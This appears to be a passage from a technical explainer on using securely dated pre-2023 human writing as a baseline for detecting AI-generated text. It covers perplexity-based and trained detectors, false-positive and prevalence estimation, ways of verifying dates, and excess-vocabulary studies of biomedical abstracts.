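# Using Pre-2023 Writing as a Human Baseline for Detecting AI-Generated Text

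## What a dated human baseline is for

A dated human baseline is a sample of writing that researchers accept as human because they can show that it predates the wide use of large language models, the programs that generate text in products such as ChatGPT. Researchers compare other writing with the baseline to judge whether a model generated a particular text, or how much of a large collection is generated. They usually set the baseline's cut-off date at November 30, 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, or somewhat earlier for safety. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detecting AI-generated Russian text, admits only human texts published before January 1, 2022, and *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) applies a similar limit to peer reviews of scientific papers. The baseline's cut-off date is separate from a model's training cut-off, the date at which the model's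 training text ends.

### Why a style feature needs a human rate

Readers often treat the em dash or the word "delve" as a sign of machine writing. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) list both among the habits of language models but point out that people use em dashes too. Journalists and academics use a lot of them, and models learned from such writing.

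How strongly a feature suggests machine authorship depends on how often it appears in machine-written articles and how often it appears in human ones. Suppose a phrase appears in 30% of machine-written articles. If it appears in 3% of human articles, finding it multiplies the odds of machine authorship by ten (30 ÷ 3). If it appears in 25% of human articles, finding it multiplies the odds by only 1.2, which is very weak evidence. The machine rate is easy to measure, since anyone can ask a model for a thousand articles and count how many contain the phrase. Measuring the human rate requires articles that were certainly written by people.

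Articles known to be human-written have been hard to find since late 2022. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026) observe in *Hitting a Moving Target* that any text on the internet may now be machine-made. Collecting new human text may mean paying writers and then finding a way to ensure they do not use a model. Older text is plentiful and often carries a date.

### Probability and perplexity

Many detectors rest on the probabilities that a language model assigns to text. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", in an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a likely next word is "blue" or "clear" and an unlikely one is "refrigerator". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens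 before it:

P(w₁…w_N) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_N | w₁…w_N₋₁)

This product shrinks as the text gets longer, so it cannot serve to compare texts of different lengths. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, where the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of its probability:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) )

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the formula with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on the text "red red red red blue". A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the same text. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model, and the second model gave four of the five words a probability of 0.8.

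A text's perplexity depends on the model and on how the text is fed into it. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* reports two scores for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the same test set: 19.44 when the text is split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the blocks overlap, which gives the model more preceding text to predict from. A baseline and the texts under suspicion must therefore be scored with the same model and settings.

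### How detectors use human text

Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity under that model and similar ones, while human text tends to have higher perplexity. A zero-shot detector uses this difference to score text with an existing model's probabilities, without training on labelled examples. The most common version, according to *DetectGPT* (2023), compares the average log probability per token with a threshold. The DetectGPT method uses a second model to make small changes to a passage, then checks whether the changes lower the passage's probability, which they tend to do if a machine wrote it.

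Raw perplexity can make machine text look human when the prompt is unusual. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If a user asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will look improbable to a detector that doesn't have the prompt, which may then classify it as human. The paper's detector, Binoculars, divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising a second model's predictions for the same text are to the first. An odd topic raises both numbers, so the division cancels much of its effect.

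Such a score can classify a text only after someone picks a threshold, and picking one requires human text even for a zero-shot method. Hans and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on reference sets with equal numbers of human and machine texts. They made the machine texts in some of these sets by giving a model the first 50 tokens of a human article and having it write the rest.

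Stylometry measures style by countable features such as word frequencies, grammar and sentence length. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, use 14 features, including the variety of the vocabulary, the share of punctuation and the depth of the grammatical parse tree. Their classifier gives each feature a weight β and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

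P(machine) = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₄x₁₄)

Here each x is a standardized feature value, and σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Half of the examples used to set the weights are human texts. If those texts contained unusually few commas, the classifier would learn to treat a normal number of commas as a sign of machine writing.

A trained detector is strictly any classifier fitted to labelled human and machine text, including the stylometric kind, but the term usually refers to neural networks that find their own features. These networks learn any difference between the two classes, relevant or not. Chatbot answers tend to be longer than human ones, so Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its length. To keep the classes from differing in subject matter, the standard precaution is to use mirrors, which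 are machine rewrites of human texts. Ren and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to collect human text from before 2022 in the relevant field and have a language model rewrite it. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) did this in *EditLens* with old product reviews, stories, news and educational web pages. In such a detector, the dated baseline provides both the human half of the training data and the source texts for the machine half.

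A prompted detector is a general-purpose language model that a user asks whether a text is human or machine-written. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, tried this with and without a guide to the signs of machine writing, which they compiled from expert readers' explanations. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) uses a prompt with separate questions about who originated the ideas and who wrote the prose, and requires an exact quotation for every observation. A bare prompt needs no human sample beyond the model's training data, but measuring how often the detector flags human work as machine-written does require one.

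### Errors on one document and on a collection

Suppose a detector goes through 10,000 documents, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as machine-written | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of human texts that the detector flags, here 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. Prevalence is the true share of machine-written or machine-edited text in the collection, here 10%.

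In a collection of recent documents of unknown origin, an investigator can count the texts a detector flags but can't tell which flags are wrong. A dated human baseline lets the investigator estimate the false-positive rate, because every flag on a human text is an error. Estimating sensitivity requires machine text that researchers generate for the purpose. Measuring a low false-positive rate also requires a large baseline. Hans and colleagues, who regard false positives as the most harmful errors, test detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, or one human text in 10,000, which a few hundred old essays cannot establish.

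Once both rates are known, the prevalence follows from the flagged share:

prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, this gives (9.9% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), or 10%, which is correct even though nobody knows which flags are right. No such correction exists for a single document. One in eleven flagged documents is human-written, and an accurate total doesn't help the people who wrote them. That proportion also depends on how common machine-written text is. If only 1% of the 10,000 documents were machine-written, the same detector would flag 90 machine texts and 99 human ones, so more than half of its flags would be wrong. Pew Research Center accordingly uses the labels to track the total share over time, but warns in its methodology that the label on an individual page is not definitive.

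The estimate for a collection assumes that the false-positive rate on the baseline also holds for the human-written part of the collection. If the detector in the example flagged 3% of recent human writing instead of 1%, the method would estimate that about 2% of a collection was machine-written even if none of it was.

### What counts as machine-written

The table puts every document in one of two rows, but much current writing fits neither. Researchers define LLM-generated text differently, and Geng and Poibeau (2025) compare several definitions in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*. Crothers and colleagues counted text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which includes a human essay whose spelling a chatbot has corrected. Wu and colleagues referred only to content that language models generate. Geng and Poibeau argue that in practice detectors target only the output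 of the most common and direct prompts, which is narrower than either definition.

Text that mixes human and AI writing is common. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked for changes to the user's own text. They distinguish text in which a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, so that every word has an identifiable author, from text in which a model paraphrases a person's paragraph. In the second kind, the ideas are the person's but much of the wording is the model's, so individual words can't be correctly labeled as human or AI.

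Several researchers have replaced the yes-or-no label with a quantity. Shan and colleagues use an edit ratio, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the edited text from the original, divided by the length of the longer version. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates separately how much of a text a model has edited and how heavily. Counting documents with these measures still requires a threshold. Pew's detector scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-generated). Pew counts pages that score 0.2 or higher as showing meaningful signs of machine authorship, and a different threshold would give a different prevalence.

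A detector's score cannot show how a document was written. According to *Humanly* (2026), a detector cannot distinguish a human draft that a model has polished from a model's draft that a person has revised. *Humanly* proposes recording the writing process instead. A dated baseline only provides examples of writing in which a modern chatbot had no part. A difference from the baseline may suggest that a model was involved, but it doesn't show what the model did.

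### Four conditions and three kinds of contamination

For any of these uses, a baseline has to meet four conditions:

1. The date is right. A web page may carry an old date and new text, which is why *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* confirms each date by two independent methods.
2. The text is human. Language models and cruder text generators existed before ChatGPT, so an early date alone does not prove a human author.
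3. The text resembles human writing of the period under judgement, in the same genre. Ren and colleagues warn that text from before 2022 is increasingly outdated.
4. The scoring model and the detector have not trained on it.

The conditions conflict. An earlier cut-off date makes human authorship more certain but the sample less like present-day writing. Old public text is also the most likely to be in a model's training data. Text from last month would reduce that risk, but it would be much harder to certify as human.

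Writers on the subject use "contamination" for failures of both the second condition and the fourth. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* uses it for machine text in the human sample. Such text makes machine habits look human. It raises the measured human rate of "delve", and when a detector correctly flags it, the result is counted as a false positive.

Jurafsky and Martin use "data contamination" for test text that was in a language model's training data. For a human reference text, "model exposure" is a clearer name. The model assigns an exposed text too high a probability, so the text's perplexity is too low. The effect is strongest when the model has memorised the text, meaning that it can reproduce it closely. Memorisation is most common for texts repeated many times in the training data. Hans and colleagues give the US Constitution as an example of a human document that looks machine-made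 for this reason. Low perplexity is also a clue in membership inference, which tries to establish whether a text was in a model's training data.

Detector overlap occurs when a test text, or a near copy of it, is in the detector's own training data. It usually distorts the measurement in the opposite direction from model exposure. A detector trained on an old news article labeled "human" will probably classify that article as human when tested, so its false-positive rate will look lower than it would on human writing outside its training data.

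## Finding text that is securely dated and human

Before using a baseline, a researcher has to decide for each text whether its date is right and whether a person wrote it. The best evidence for a date is a fixed copy held by a third party, such as a web crawl, a complete downloadable copy of an encyclopedia (a dump), or a printed book. A versioned record, such as a wiki page's edit history, is somewhat weaker because whoever runs the site also controls the dates. The date a web archive first recorded the page's address is weaker still. A date shown on the page itself is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest.

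### Frozen copies

Common Crawl, a nonprofit project, has collected web pages since 2008 and offers more than 100 billion of them for free. According to *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl* (Thompson, 2024), the project stores the crawler's request and the server's complete response for each page. A separate index lists the address, the time of retrieval to the second, and a hash, which is a short string computed from the response that would almost certainly change if the response did. In one of Thompson's examples, the crawler fetched the specification of XML, a format for structured documents, at 17:36:57 on June 13, 2021. Text taken from that record existed on that day, even if the live page has since changed.

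A capture gives only the latest date the text could have been written. The World Wide Web Consortium published that edition of the XML specification in 2008, 13 years before the crawler fetched it. A 2021 capture date is enough to rule out ChatGPT, but not to match the baseline to a period, because pages captured that year also include writing from many earlier years. Printed books have the same limit, since a 2015 printing may reproduce a text from 1950.

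Anyone relying on a crawl has to trust the organization that recorded the time. According to *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a cryptographic timestamp lets anyone verify that a text existed before a given time without trusting the person who stamped it. Like a crawl date, the timestamp gives only a latest possible date, and nobody can apply it retroactively. If a 2019 essay was first stamped in 2024, the timestamp proves only that the essay existed by 2024.

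### Versioned records

Wikis, preprint servers and software repositories keep dated versions of a text. A good version history is more informative than a single capture because it shows when each passage first appeared, but its reliability depends on whoever maintains it. In Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, authors can give a change any date they like. The owner of a website can also alter its database.

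The dates on old forum posts can be false. Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory* estimates that PhysicsForums, a science discussion site founded in 2001, contained about 115,000 machine-written posts with false dates and the names of real users. One of them, dated 2007, describes its author as a language model from OpenAI, which was founded in 2015. The forum had looked like an ideal source of early human writing because it had kept its old posts and web addresses for two decades.

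The forum numbers its posts in sequence, so a post with a higher number should have a later date. The investigators plotted a sample of 30,000 posts and found high-numbered posts with old dates. Some of these were legitimate, because the forum had imported about 150,000 posts from another site in 2022 and kept their original dates. After excluding those, the investigators traced the falsely dated posts to several waves between March 2023 and early 2024. An outside copy of one user's profile supported the finding, since it listed 74 posts in 2019 and the profile later listed 2,891. In *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"*, the forum's owner, Bernhardt, admitted adding machine-written replies to old threads through real accounts. He said he had mistaken the accounts for those of spammers from a decade earlier and had since removed the material.

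The backdated posts made up 1.6% of the site's posts. Suppose a researcher had drawn a random sample of the forum in 2024, accepted the printed dates, and tested a detector that flags 90% of machine text and never flags human text. The measured false-positive rate would have been about 1.4% instead of zero. A crawl from before March 2023 contains none of these posts, but one from 2024 still contains them, even though the owner has cleaned the live site.

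### First-seen dates and the C4 audit

For a page with no version history, researchers often look up when a web archive first captured its address. The text saved in that capture is stronger evidence than the text on the live page, which may have changed since. Klimin (2026), in *ReGKG-2025*, notes that a replayed page can combine an archived document with data from another date, so the stored file is safer to use than the page as the archive displays it.

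Archives also miss many pages. *Carbon Dating The Web* (SalahEldeen and Nelson, 2013) cites earlier work in which between 16% and 79% of addresses had an archived copy, depending on where the researchers had found the addresses. The paper adds that archives often reach a page long after its creation and sometimes withhold new captures for 6 to 12 months. Its dating tool used other traces besides archives, such as the first tweet that linked to a page. In a test on 1,200 pages with known creation dates, the tool produced a date for 75.9% of them and the correct date for 32.78%. A tweet or link from 2012 is good evidence that an address existed then, but weak evidence of the page's wording.

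The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, contains 365 million documents from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, filtered to leave natural English. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) estimated the age of this text. They sampled a million addresses at random and looked up when the Internet Archive, which runs the largest public web archive, had first indexed them. By this measure, 92% of the text dated from 2011 to 2019, and a long tail of pages was 10 to 20 years older than the crawl. However, the archive had indexed only about 65% of the addresses in C4.

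These dates can err in either direction. The archive sometimes indexes a page many months after its creation, which makes the text look newer than it is. An address can also be much older than its text, as when a site's front page has existed since 2003 but its owner rewrites it every week. Neither error affects whether a C4 document belongs in a baseline, because the crawl sets April 2019 as the latest possible date for the whole corpus, including the 35% of addresses with no archive date. The errors matter when a researcher wants to compare writing from different years, such as 2012 and 2018.

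Such frozen copies also outlast their originals. Jesse Dodge, the audit's lead author, told Scientific American that text scraped from a public website in 2018 will remain available even if the site takes it down.

A securely dated corpus can still be unrepresentative. C4 excludes every document that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign documents to dialects and found that this filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. A false-positive rate measured on C4 would therefore be very weak evidence of the rate for writers of the dialects that the filter removed most often.

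### Dates on the page

Web servers can send a "Last-Modified" date along with a page. Thompson found one on about 17% of pages in Common Crawl. On two crawl days in September 2023, 53% of these dates matched the moment of the crawl exactly, and 70% fell within three seconds of it. This is probably because server software assembles many pages from a database on request and labels them with the current time. According to SalahEldeen and Nelson, many servers are also deliberately set to send recent dates so that search engines will keep coming back. Both practices make old text look new, so they exclude some usable pages from a baseline but do not let machine text in.

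The date printed on a page can be earlier than the text, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A site owner can rewrite an article and leave the old date in place, or publish a new article under an old date. Klimin's work provides a partial check on such dates. GDELT, a database that tracks world news, lost about two and a half weeks of data in June and July 2025, and Klimin rebuilt part of it from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. For each of 281,620 articles, Klimin compared the publication time stated in the page with the time of capture. In 8,062 cases, or 2.9%, the capture came before the stated publication time. Both times cannot be right if they refer to the same text. Klimin suggests that the date may have been extracted incorrectly or that the page may have changed later.

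The check behind the 2.9% figure catches only publication dates that are too late, so the figure does not estimate how often a baseline would wrongly admit a text. A backdated article would show a long delay between its stated publication date and its first capture, which looks the same as slow archiving. The delay is more informative for news, because archives visit news sites often. Among Klimin's articles with a publication time accurate to the minute, the median delay was 5.7 hours for the Internet Archive and 1.2 hours for Common Crawl. A five-year delay would be suspicious for a news article but unremarkable for a little-read blog.

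Checking a date by two methods, as *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* does, helps only if the methods are independent. Many news URLs contain a date, but the publisher supplies both that date and the one on the page, so Klimin treats URL dates as a consistency check and not as separate proof.

The content of a text also gives some idea of its age. In *AD3*, Ray, Dasgupta and Talukdar (2019) trained a neural network to guess an article's year of publication from its words, grammar and references to events. It chose the right year for 68.2% of Associated Press articles from 1995 to 2010 and for 62.2% of *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 1996. An error rate of about a third is too high to rely on when deciding whether to admit an individual text. Content is more useful for catching wrong dates, since a post that mentions the Covid-19 pandemic can't have been written in 2018. A detector can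 also learn to use such references as clues, which causes separate problems when researchers build test sets.

### Machine text older than ChatGPT

Machine translation is the best-documented kind of early machine text. The largest single source in C4 is Google's patent site, which uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English. Dodge and colleagues counted the patents by issuing office and found that more than 10% of them came from offices that require a language other than English. The share of machine-translated patents could be lower, because some of those offices also accept translations supplied by the applicant. Researchers can avoid the problem by excluding the site. Many older patents were also converted from scanned pages to text by optical character recognition software, which misspells some words and skips others. These errors, which also occur in scanned books, would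 tend to raise a text's perplexity.

In languages with less text on the web, dropping a few sites would not be enough. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) examined sentences that appear on the web in many languages at once and found the translations poor enough to suggest that machines had produced them. Such text made up a large fraction of the web text in lower-resource languages. A baseline in one of these languages could therefore be correctly dated and still consist largely of machine output. Translation systems from before 2022 did not necessarily write like a modern chatbot, so a detector might not flag their output, but it would still distort any count of how often people use a word or construction.

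Text generated from templates is older still. The Associated Press began generating company earnings reports from financial data in 2014 and was soon publishing about 3,000 a quarter. These reports are reliably dated and come from a respected news agency. Spam was usually cruder. Hall of Dreams recalls that most bots around 2016 posted identical messages, and that the best text generators of the time were Markov chains, programs that choose each word based on what usually follows the previous few. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from a baseline eliminates much of this material.

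Language models produced some public text before ChatGPT. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released the full version that November. When the investigators at Hall of Dreams tried a GPT-2 bot on Reddit in 2019, readers noticed it within hours. GPT-3 was much more fluent. OpenAI opened it to selected users in June 2020, and companies such as Copy.ai and Jasper soon built writing tools on it, mainly for marketing. In March 2021, OpenAI reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and that it was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day. The applications included games and search tools as well as writing aids, so only part of that output can have reached public pages. Running a second detector over old crawls gives a rough estimate of how much did, although the estimate includes that detector's own false positives.

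### Choosing the cut-off date

The usual candidates for the cut-off date compare as follows:

| Cut-off date | Machine text that could still be in the sample | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 (GPT-2 announced) | Translation, templates and simple generators | Almost 8 years |
| June 2020 (GPT-3 opened to selected users) | The above, plus GPT-2 | 6½ years |
| End of 2021 | The above, plus GPT-3 from approved users and six weeks of general access | 5 years |
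| November 30, 2022 (ChatGPT released) | The above, plus 11 more months of general access to GPT-3 | 4 years |

The end of 2021 is a convenient compromise because OpenAI approved GPT-3 users individually until that November, when it removed the waiting list. C4 meets an even stricter standard in practice because its text comes from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, made when OpenAI had released only the smallest version of GPT-2.

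How much early machine text a baseline can tolerate depends on what it has to measure. If a share *c* of the supposedly human sample is machine text, a detector's measured false-positive rate will be:

measured rate = (1 − c) × true false-positive rate + c × sensitivity

Suppose one text in 1,000 in the baseline is machine-written and the detector flags 90% of such texts. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 1% will appear to have a rate of 1.09%. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, using this figure would lower the estimated prevalence from 10% to 9.9%. But if the true rate is 0.01%, it will appear to be 0.1%, ten times too high. Contamination that barely affects an estimate for a large collection can therefore make it impossible to verify the very low error rates that matter when a detector judges individuals.

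The right cut-off also depends on genre. ChatGPT's release is probably adequate for court opinions or personal letters, but mid-2020 is safer for marketing copy, which early GPT-3 tools were designed to write. A researcher who is unsure can measure the same quantity with two cut-offs. If the results agree, the choice makes little difference. If they differ, the cause could be early machine text or ordinary language drift, and the researcher can't tell which from the dates alone.

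### Collections of older writing

Besides Common Crawl and C4, the Internet Archive holds about a trillion archived pages. Ray and colleagues used about 1.3 million Associated Press and *New York Times* articles from Gigaword, a news corpus. News publishers also keep archives. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025) argues that these may become some media companies' most valuable asset because they record the reporting and language of a period that nobody can recreate.

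Even very large archives have gaps. Of the 5,548 news sources Klimin selected, 529 had no archived addresses in the period, and another 713 had addresses but no retrievable text. Klimin warns that an archive's size is not evidence of balanced coverage. A baseline built from archives will tend to contain the sites that crawlers visit.

John Graham-Cumming, then chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, created the best-known guide to such collections. The Register (2025) reports that he registered the domain lowbackgroundsteel.ai in March 2023 and began posting there about sources of data from before the AI boom of 2022. One example is the Arctic Code Vault, a snapshot of public software repositories from February 2020. He publicized the catalogue more widely in June 2025. *Low-background Steel* (jgrahamc, 2025), the announcement he submitted to the discussion site Hacker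 News, describes its subject as "content without AI contamination". The catalogue is a list of places to look, so a researcher still has to check the dates and authorship of individual texts.

The name refers to steel made before the first nuclear explosions in 1945. Later tests spread radioactive particles through the atmosphere, and some ended up in new steel. Makers of sensitive radiation detectors therefore looked for older metal, including steel from German warships scuttled in 1919. The programmer and artist Kyle McDonald made a similar comparison on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset*. The encyclopedia article *Low-background steel* dates the metaphor to 2025, which is more than two years too late.

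The comparison with steel shows why old text is useful, but it is inexact in several ways. The most important difference for detection is that a laboratory can measure a piece of steel's radioactivity directly, without knowing when the steel was made, but no instrument can measure machine authorship that way. Using a detector to certify text as human would be circular, because detectors themselves depend on such text, so the evidence that old text is human has to come from its documentation.

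New steel has become less contaminated, but nothing similar is removing machine text from new writing. Background radiation peaked in 1963 and then fell as countries stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground, and the newsletter Glacial Errata reports that new steel is now clean enough for some uses that once required old steel. Lab News' *Epochs of contamination* goes further, saying that modern steelmaking produces uncontaminated metal anyway and that scientists never needed much old steel. Even writing from before November 2022 contains some machine text, as the patents in C4 show.

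Unlike steel from 1919, which is still good, writing from 1919 is a poor guide to how people write now. Text can be copied endlessly, so the supply never runs out, but AI companies can train models on the same copies, a problem that steel doesn't have.

### Three admission decisions

For a baseline of English essays with a cut-off at the end of 2021, the rule is to admit only wording that a third party can be shown to have held by that date, and then to check it for signs of machine authorship.

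If a page appears in a 2021 crawl, the researcher can use the text in the crawl file, but should not replace it with a cleaner copy from the live site. The crawled text was written no later than the day of the capture. If the page also prints a date of 2014, the researcher can record that as the probable date of writing, for use in comparisons between periods. The researcher still has to check that a person wrote the text. A personal essay would probably pass this test. A page that exists in a dozen languages, or a product description from a marketing site, might not, because translation software and GPT-3 writing tools were both available in 2021.

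A researcher should leave out a blog post that is dated 2019 but was first archived in 2024. The only evidence for 2019 is the date on the page, and the author could have written or rewritten the post at any time before the 2024 capture. A link to the post from 2019 shows only that the address existed, but an email newsletter or an earlier crawl containing the same wording would be enough, provided that someone other than the author had kept the copy. The late capture does not suggest that the author is lying, since the Internet Archive had no record of about a third of the addresses in C4. Because the post is only unverified, the researcher should not count it as an example of machine writing either.

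When a paper was posted in 2021 and revised in 2024, the researcher can include the 2021 version if the preprint server kept it as a separate file, but should exclude the revision. The authors may have rewritten only the introduction, or they may have run the whole paper through a chatbot to improve the English. If the original file is gone, the paper should be excluded unless another copy survives, such as in the printed proceedings of a 2021 conference. Preprint servers commonly list a paper under its original submission date but supply the latest version by default, so a script that filters by submission date and downloads the default file would add 2024 wording to the baseline under a 2021 date.

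## Comparing word use before and after the cut-off

A dated human baseline lets researchers compare how many texts contained a given word before the cut-off date with how many contain it now. They have two main ways to estimate from these counts how common AI-generated text is, both designed for large collections. The excess-vocabulary method extends a word's earlier trend and measures how far recent text departs from it. The mixture method finds the blend of a human sample and a machine sample that best fits the recent text.

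### Excess vocabulary

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method used to estimate deaths from the Covid pandemic. Statisticians had compared total deaths with the number expected from earlier years, and the paper made the same comparison for word use. It covered 15.1 million English abstracts published from 2010 to 2024 and listed in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For each year, the researchers calculated the share of abstracts that contained each word at least once.

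They then projected the share to expect in 2024 from the shares in 2021 and 2022:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

If a word appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.2% in 2022, the formula extends that increase of 0.2 percentage points a year to give an expected share of 2.6% in 2024. If the word was becoming less common, the formula keeps its expected share at the 2022 level. This share is higher than it would be if the decline continued, so any excess is smaller. Kobak and colleagues left 2023 out of the projection because chatbots could already have affected that year's abstracts.

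Two measures compare the observed share p with the expected share q:

δ = p − q (the gap)

r = p ÷ q (the ratio)

The gap is useful for finding common words such as "potential". In 2024, the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected (a gap of 0.052). The ratio is useful for finding rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected (a ratio of 28.0).

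In a follow-up study, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) used papers from PubMed Central, a repository of open-access research, and fitted a straight line to the 60 months from 2018 to 2022. The line predicts that 33% of abstracts would contain "these" in December 2025, but 50% did. The gap is 0.50 − 0.33 = 0.17, and the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.33, or about 1.5. A gap of 17 percentage points across thousands of abstracts needs an explanation, even though finding "these" in a single abstract is almost no evidence of LLM use.

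### Why the gap is a lower bound

Of every 100 abstracts from December 2025, 50 contain "these", and about 33 would have without language models. If models caused the increase, they must have added the word to at least 17. They may have edited many more, because a model can edit an abstract without adding "these", including one that already had the word.

The same argument can be written as an equation. Let α be the share of abstracts that a model has touched, and let m be the share of those abstracts that contain the word. Then:

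p = (1 − α) × q + α × m

α = (p − q) ÷ (m − q)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it cannot be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place gives the smallest possible α:

α ≥ (p − q) ÷ (1 − q) ≥ p − q

For "these", the middle expression is 0.17 ÷ 0.67, or 25%, which is a stronger bound than the plain gap of 17%.

The bound holds only if q is right, which requires that human writers would have followed the earlier trend without chatbots. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish direct use of a chatbot from people picking up words that chatbots use often, although they expect the second effect to be much smaller and slower.

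A set of words gives a higher bound than any single word, because an edited abstract that lacks "crucial" may contain "notably". Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts with at least one word from a set, and did this for two sets. The first had 291 style words, each found in fewer than 2% of abstracts, and its gap was 13.6%. The second had ten common words, such as "across", "additionally" and "insights", and its gap was 13.4%. The agreement is reassuring because the sets share no words. The average, 13.5%, is the study's lower bound for 2024. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers each year, so that comes to at least 200,000 papers.

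Adding words eventually stops helping. Once nearly every human abstract contains some word in the set, the share has little room to rise and the estimate becomes unstable. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore tried sets of different sizes, discarded those with large statistical errors, and kept the one with the highest bound under the stronger formula. Because almost every recent text contained a word from the chosen set, m was probably close to 1, and they treated the result as an estimate of α itself. They applied this to 1.19 million papers:

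| | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The figures for full papers are higher partly because a paper counts if a model wrote or edited any part of it. In random 255-word excerpts, the December estimate was 68% for Discussion sections and 32% for Methods sections. Length affects any count of this kind because a longer text has more chances to contain a given word.

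The stronger formula, unlike the plain gap, assumes that people who use models would otherwise have used the marker words as often as everyone else. Holzwarth and colleagues' own country figures cast doubt on this. In 2022, a fixed set of marker words appeared in 75% of papers whose first author worked in China and 93% of those from the United States. Estimated model use in 2025 was 82% for China and 39% for the United States. The heaviest users therefore seem to be people who had used these words less often.

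Suppose that, without language models, 75% of papers in one group and 93% in another of equal size would contain a marker word. Models edit 80% of the first group's papers and 40% of the second's, and always add a marker word. The true overall share of edited papers is 60%, but the formula applied to all the papers together gives 71%. Holzwarth and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated texts and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation gave all human writers the same word frequencies, so it could not have revealed this problem. The formula can also underestimate the share, because some edited papers contain no marker word. The 89% is a reasonable estimate, but it is less secure than a true lower bound. Surveys also point to heavy use. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for help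 with writing.

### The Covid years

Events also change which words people use, so a large excess is not enough to show that language models caused it. Kobak and colleagues repeated their analysis for every year from 2013 to 2023. "Ebola" had a ratio of 9.9 in 2015, and "zika" had a ratio of 40.4 in 2017, higher than that of "delves". During the pandemic, words such as "coronavirus" and "lockdown" reached ratios above 1,000 and gaps of up to 0.06, slightly larger than the gap for "potential" in 2024.

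The excess words of 2024 differed from those of the pandemic in both number and kind. Kobak and colleagues counted 190 excess words in 2021, at the height of the Covid literature, and 454 in 2024. They sorted the excess words from all years into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate", without seeing which year each word came from. Almost all the excess words of the pandemic were content words, such as "respiratory" and the drug name "remdesivir". Almost all those of 2024 were style words, and two-thirds of these were verbs. Researchers writing about a new disease need different content words, but they have no reason to use style words such as "showcasing" more often.

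Four words ("covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars") had a combined gap of 6.9% in 2021, about half the 13.5% gap for style words in 2024. The 6.9% is close to the actual share of abstracts about Covid, since those abstracts almost have to name the disease. But 13.5% is only a minimum for the share of abstracts that a model has edited, because an edited abstract need not contain any particular word.

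Changes in formatting can also look like changes in writing. Some journals start adding a copyright notice or a line naming the editor to every abstract, and the words in the added text appear to surge that year. Kobak and colleagues removed such text from 286,744 abstracts before counting words.

### The mixture method

The excess vocabulary method needs no machine-written sample. This helps because nobody knows exactly which models scientists use or what they ask those models to do, but without a sample, m remains unknown. The mixture method estimates m by having a model write a sample.

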